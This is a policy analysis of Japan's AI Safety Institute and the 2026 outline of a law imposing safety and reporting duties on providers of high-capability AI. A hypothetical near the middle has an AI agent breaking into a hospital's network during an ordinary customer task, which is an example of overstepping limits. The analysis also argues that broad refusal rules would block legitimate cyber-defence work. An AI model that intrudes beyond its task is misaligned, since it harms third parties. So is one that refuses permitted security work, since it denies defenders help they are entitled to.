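J-AISI has long depended on people with other jobs, and will continue to do so for some time despite the expansion. J-AISI's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), dated a week after the prime minister's instruction, advertises for both recruits and people on loan. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend staff for 13 posts. The loaned staff would arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years.

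Five of the 13 would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on administration, and three on AI security and national security. One would deal with institutes abroad and one with surveys of AI use. None of these job descriptions mentions testing frontier models. Even if all 13 arrived and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and still need about 16 more to reach 60. The government says the institute is recruiting AI engineers for this, mainly researchers.

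The Liberal Democratic Party wants every ministry to second someone to the institute because every ministry needs its own experts on AI safety. This is reasonable, since people who return after two years would take that knowledge back with them. But testing frontier models takes practice, and an institute that replaces its people every year or two will keep losing experienced testers.

The party also asked for salaries higher and more flexible than those of civil servants. The Cabinet Office replied in its January paper that the economy ministry and IPA were changing the pay rules to allow this. Higher pay should help, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's institute has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. One likely attraction is that, according to the Cabinet Office's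 comparison, the British staff have privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power.

To make J-AISI's funding steadier, the government is considering regular money from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and joint supervision by both. Joint supervision would require a change in the law. It would bring the institute closer to the centre of AI policy but could make its independence harder to defend. The Cabinet Office calls J-AISI a neutral third party, yet proposes that its purpose be to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. An evaluator with that purpose may find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about a model that the government wants people to adopt. Critics question the independence of the American centre, whose staff report to the White House.

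J-AISI also risks taking on too much. During consultations in March 2026, participants told officials to set priorities that fit the institute's resources and timetable. The April paper nevertheless has it working on healthcare, finance, education, robots, power grids, international standards and weapons risks, which would be a lot even for 100 people.

### Access to the models

More staff will not help J-AISI much if companies do not give it access to their models. The Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers around the world commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release, and that the institute sign agreements with the main developers.

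The institute already has a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive visited Takaichi. The two agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. This is an achievement for an office of about thirty people. But the Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not mention access to unreleased models, which the new testing function needs most.

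Britain's experience suggests that a larger institute would not by itself secure access to models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, but has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has come under threat. Japan would be in a weaker position because its institute is smaller and has less of a record to offer developers in return for access.

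Working with other institutes can make up for some of this. Thirty researchers and engineers took part in J-AISI's first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (Akinai, 2026). Such meetings spread testing methods, but they don't give either country access to a model that its developer has declined to share.

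The government has been moving from agreements towards law. On 10 July 2026, Takaichi said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen J-AISI so that it could evaluate high-capability AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the working group's outline of 18 November would require providers of such AI to take safety measures and report to the state. Officials would then get information they now have to ask for, but the reporting duty alone would not let J-AISI run its own tests on a model.

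## The case for binding duties on the most capable AI

Supporters of binding duties want a law that covers a few companies and a few dangers. They argue that the most capable AI models can now help people carry out serious cyberattacks or acts of terrorism, and that the companies offering these models know far more about the danger than the government does. The government has asked companies for this information, and some have declined. In autumn 2026 the government accepted much of this argument and began preparing a bill to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

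### What changed during 2026

AI-assisted hacking seems to have worried the government most. In June, officials drafted the second Basic Plan with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind and stressed the growing risk of attacks that exploit AI, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report. The final plan relied largely on potential victims to protect themselves. The Cabinet Office wanted executives to take charge of the risk and to use frontier AI to find and fix their organizations' weaknesses sooner. This approach puts no duty on the company whose model the attackers use.

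By October officials were also concerned about terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and about models that behave in ways nobody intended. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), they set up a working group because high-capability AI might put people's lives in grave danger. The group's outline of 18 November adds that the EU and California already impose duties on companies that develop or provide AI.

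Most of this case is about harm that might happen. That is reasonable for a law meant to prevent rare disasters, but it gives little idea of how likely such a disaster is in Japan. The foreign laws lower the cost of complying with Japanese duties, because the largest developers already have to meet similar ones elsewhere, but they don't make the danger any greater.

The government still wants to promote AI. On 1 October Prime Minister Takaichi called the use of high-capability AI throughout society indispensable to Japan's growth strategy, and asked for a plan by the end of the year to speed up that use. The same month, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group that a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation no longer fitted the problem. On 9 November Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that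 Japan would review the Act and related rules.

### Thirty days of drafting

Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. The other members are two professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 and the danger of regulating too much. Some ideas they raised went further than the later outline, such as emergency orders where public safety was at stake and direct penalties for unsafe conduct itself.

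On 11 November the secretariat presented a grid that divides AI by capability and risks by type. The grid assigns hard law to only one of its four boxes.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability | New legal duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The secretariat also distinguished companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. It wanted to regulate providers first, since existing laws mostly cover users.

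The third meeting, on 18 November, took place on paper: the secretariat circulated an outline to the members. It limits the specified risks to serious disorder that AI causes through misuse, such as cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, or through unexpected behaviour. Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists five items that the outline would put into law:

- a duty on providers to take measures that keep their AI safe;
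- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer the government's requests for reports;
- a government power to recommend safety measures and then order them;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
- a wider role for J-AISI.

The secretariat's draft a week earlier had no item on J-AISI, and treated reporting as a single duty.

The group met again on 27 November, when the government's advisers outlined the bill. According to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

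The outline of a bill came thirty days after the first meeting, which is fast for a law with penalties. The public could follow little of the argument because the minutes name no speakers and the Cabinet Office has withheld some of the companies' submissions. According to a Kyodo News report of 11 November, relayed in Chinese by IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year. It also expects to adopt a third Basic Plan around June 2027.

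### What the duties would involve

A later Kyodo report, relayed in IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), gives the clearest account of the safety measures. Companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. They would also have to stop it from doing things outside its task, such as breaking into another company's servers.

The duty to refuse could hinder cyber defence if the drafters word it broadly. Security staff ask many of the same questions as hackers because they need to know how an attack works to stop it. The second Basic Plan tells organisations to use frontier AI for this purpose. A rule that made models refuse all such questions would therefore weaken the defence that the government recommended in July. Providers could avoid this by checking who their users are and giving trusted ones more help.

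The outline describes its penalties as "indirect". A company would become liable to a penalty if it failed to do what officials asked, but not merely for having poor safeguards. The working group thought it wrong to directly punish acts or omissions in AI research, development or use.

This is reasonable because "measures that keep AI safe" is a vague standard, and companies can't easily tell in advance whether they have met it. An order can spell out what a particular company must do and by when. But a company can neglect safety until officials notice, then comply without paying a fine.

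The outline is less clear about when a penalty would apply. One passage mentions companies that ignore a recommendation, but the list of items includes only reports and orders. In Kyodo's account, a company would first receive a recommendation, then an order if it ignored the recommendation, and a penalty only if it still refused. It is also uncertain whether a company would be penalized just for failing to volunteer a report of serious harm. If so, the penalty would be more direct than the label suggests.

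The 18 November outline gives no amounts for fines. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on the small technology site Paktechstan, lists fines of up to ¥100 million, prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and public naming. These details are unconfirmed, as none of them appear in the Jiji and Kyodo reports. A ¥100 million fine, about $628,000, would mean little to the largest AI companies, and inspections or public naming might worry them more.

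### A cyberattack, under the present Act and under the outline

Suppose a foreign company offers a chatbot that millions of people in Japan use. Criminals get it to find weaknesses in a Japanese hospital group's network and write code that exploits them. The hospitals lose access to their patient records for a week.

Under the present Act, the police can try to find and pursue the criminals for the attack. The government can open an Article 16 inquiry, because the attack has clearly harmed people's rights. It can ask the company what safeguards it had, how the criminals got round them and whether others are doing the same. The company has a duty to cooperate, but faces no penalty if it sends a vague reply or none. Officials can advise it to improve the model and criticise it publicly if it doesn't, but they can't order it to act.

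If a researcher had warned officials a month before the attack that the chatbot was helping hackers, they might not even have been able to demand a report under Article 16, because nobody had yet been harmed.

Under the outline, the same case would go differently:

1. Before the attack, the company would already have a duty to guard against this kind of misuse, provided that its model was capable enough and had enough users in Japan.
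2. After the attack, the company would have to report the harm. It might not have noticed the misuse, so officials could also demand a report themselves once the police or the hospitals found signs that the criminals had used the model.
3. If the company ignored that demand, it would face a penalty.
4. If officials found its safeguards inadequate, they would recommend specific improvements. J-AISI might test the model for them.
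5. If the company did not act on the recommendation, they would order it to.
6. If it disobeyed the order, it would face a further penalty.

If serious harm seemed likely, officials could also start by demanding a report, without waiting for an attack. This is probably the biggest practical gain, because the state would get the information while there was still time to warn hospitals.

The outline would do less for the victims. None of its five items concerns compensation, so the hospitals would have to sue under ordinary law. The outline also does not settle whether an order could make the company withdraw its model from Japan while it repaired the safeguards. Going through a recommendation and then an order could take weeks, during which other criminals could use the same weakness. The emergency orders that members discussed in October would deal with this problem.

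Suppose instead that the company's AI agent broke into the hospitals' network while doing an ordinary job for a customer, without anyone having planned it. The police might find no one who intended a crime. Existing law helps much less here, and a duty on the provider to prevent such intrusions would fill the gap.

### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan on 11 November. The Cabinet Office has published four of their submissions, but not those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes three of the four.

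Anthropic Japan went furthest in support of regulation. It called voluntary action by AI companies insufficient, and backed clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested that the law require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, and asked Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty.

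Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. It wanted any duty to report incidents to fit with existing cyber-incident reporting and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country, or whether it publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

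SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, was most concerned about competition from abroad. It argued that if the law did not cover services that foreign companies run from servers abroad, the burden would fall on providers that take precautions in Japan. It asked officials to request only the information they need and to protect trade secrets.

Each proposal would benefit the company that made it. Anthropic already faces duties abroad, so it would have less work if every country accepted the same report. The standards Google proposes for everyone would also bind its smaller rivals. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and Anthropic's is more telling because the company is asking for binding rules on itself.

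The outline that followed a week later includes several of the companies' requests: consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets, no duplicate paperwork, and coverage of foreign services. The companies may have had less influence than this suggests, because members had already asked in October for clear rules and effective enforcement abroad.

### Where to draw the line

The hardest drafting question is which models count as high-capability AI. The working group's papers compare two foreign laws that use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The figures below come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

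| Law | Models covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations or more, presumed to pose systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| State laws in the US, such as California's | 10²⁶ operations or more | $1 million |
| Japan's outline | Able to play a central part in causing grave harm; no figure yet | No amount yet |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's threshold but not California's.

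A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computing it will use, and so whether the law will cover it. That would give companies the certainty the working group wants for them. But as members pointed out in October, developers will need less and less computing to train equally capable models, so a later model below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it today.

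Measured capability fits the outline's purpose better, because officials care about what a model can do, not how its developer made it. But measuring capability requires agreed tests, and a model's score depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it. A small developer might also have to pay for an expensive evaluation just to learn that the law doesn't apply.

Evaluators could settle much of this by giving the same hacking and CBRNE tests to models on both sides of the compute thresholds. If models below the thresholds did nearly as well as those above, compute alone would be a poor guide to these capabilities. Japan could also use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which of those developers have further duties. Either way, someone would have to run or check the tests, and J-AISI does not yet have enough staff to do this on a large scale.

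The outline also considers excluding AI whose specialised design makes it low-risk. Companies that build another firm's model into their own products would probably have lighter duties, on the grounds that the original provider has already made the model safe. Many Japanese businesses use AI this way, so the exemption would keep most of them outside the new rules.

### Foreign providers

Under the outline, the law should "naturally" cover a foreign AI service if enough people in Japan use it. Few people dispute the principle, since foreign companies make many of the models that worry the government.

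Enforcement is more difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese businesses that officials can write to and customers in Japan they wouldn't want to lose. A provider with no office or assets in the country could ignore a fine. The bill could require such providers to appoint a representative in Japan, but that works only if they are willing to do so. The bill's wording on how officials deliver an order abroad will show how seriously the drafters have taken this problem, though it won't be tested until a foreign company refuses to comply.

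Counting Japanese users also leaves a gap. The working group chose this criterion partly so that companies would know when they had a duty in Japan. But hackers abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses. The provider might have no duties under Japanese law, however capable the model was.

### Before release or after harm

Google's objection to duties before release has some merit. A company can't foresee every misuse, and if Japan required more than other countries did, Japanese users might get new models later. Officials also learn from incident reports what has actually gone wrong.

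Reports made only after serious damage come too late to prevent the disasters the law is meant to stop. The outline would require companies to take safety measures before any incident and would let officials demand information when harm was only likely. But its five items do not include government approval or compulsory testing before release. J-AISI would still depend on agreements with developers for early access to models, unless the bill makes testing part of the institute's wider role.

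The best evidence on this point would come from the institutes that already test unreleased models. If they regularly find dangerous weaknesses that developers missed, and the developers then fix them, a duty to allow such tests would be worth some delay. If developers nearly always find the same problems themselves, reports of their own tests might be enough.

### Trade secrets and open-weight models

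Companies such as SB Intuitions worry that reporting to the government could reveal how they build their models. The working group accepts that many of these techniques are trade secrets, and wants officials to take this into account when they apply the law. But officials can't judge a safeguard if the company won't explain how it works. These needs may conflict less than they seem to, because an inspector usually needs test results and incident records more than training methods. A published list of what a report must contain, with strict limits on who may read it, would address most of SB Intuitions' concern.

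The outline is poorly suited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The new duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service, but someone who runs a model on their own computer has no such provider and can remove the model's safeguards. If officials ordered the developer to improve the model, copies already in use would not change. In October members also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

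Google's proposal to hold open-weight models to the same standards would at least stop developers from escaping the law by publishing their weights. But Japanese researchers and small companies benefit from models they can adapt freely, and strict duties might discourage developers from releasing them. The lighter treatment of companies that build on someone else's model is also based on the assumption that the original provider has a legal duty to make the model safe. If an open-weight model is anonymous, nobody would have that duty unless the bill gives it to the company that offers the model to the public.
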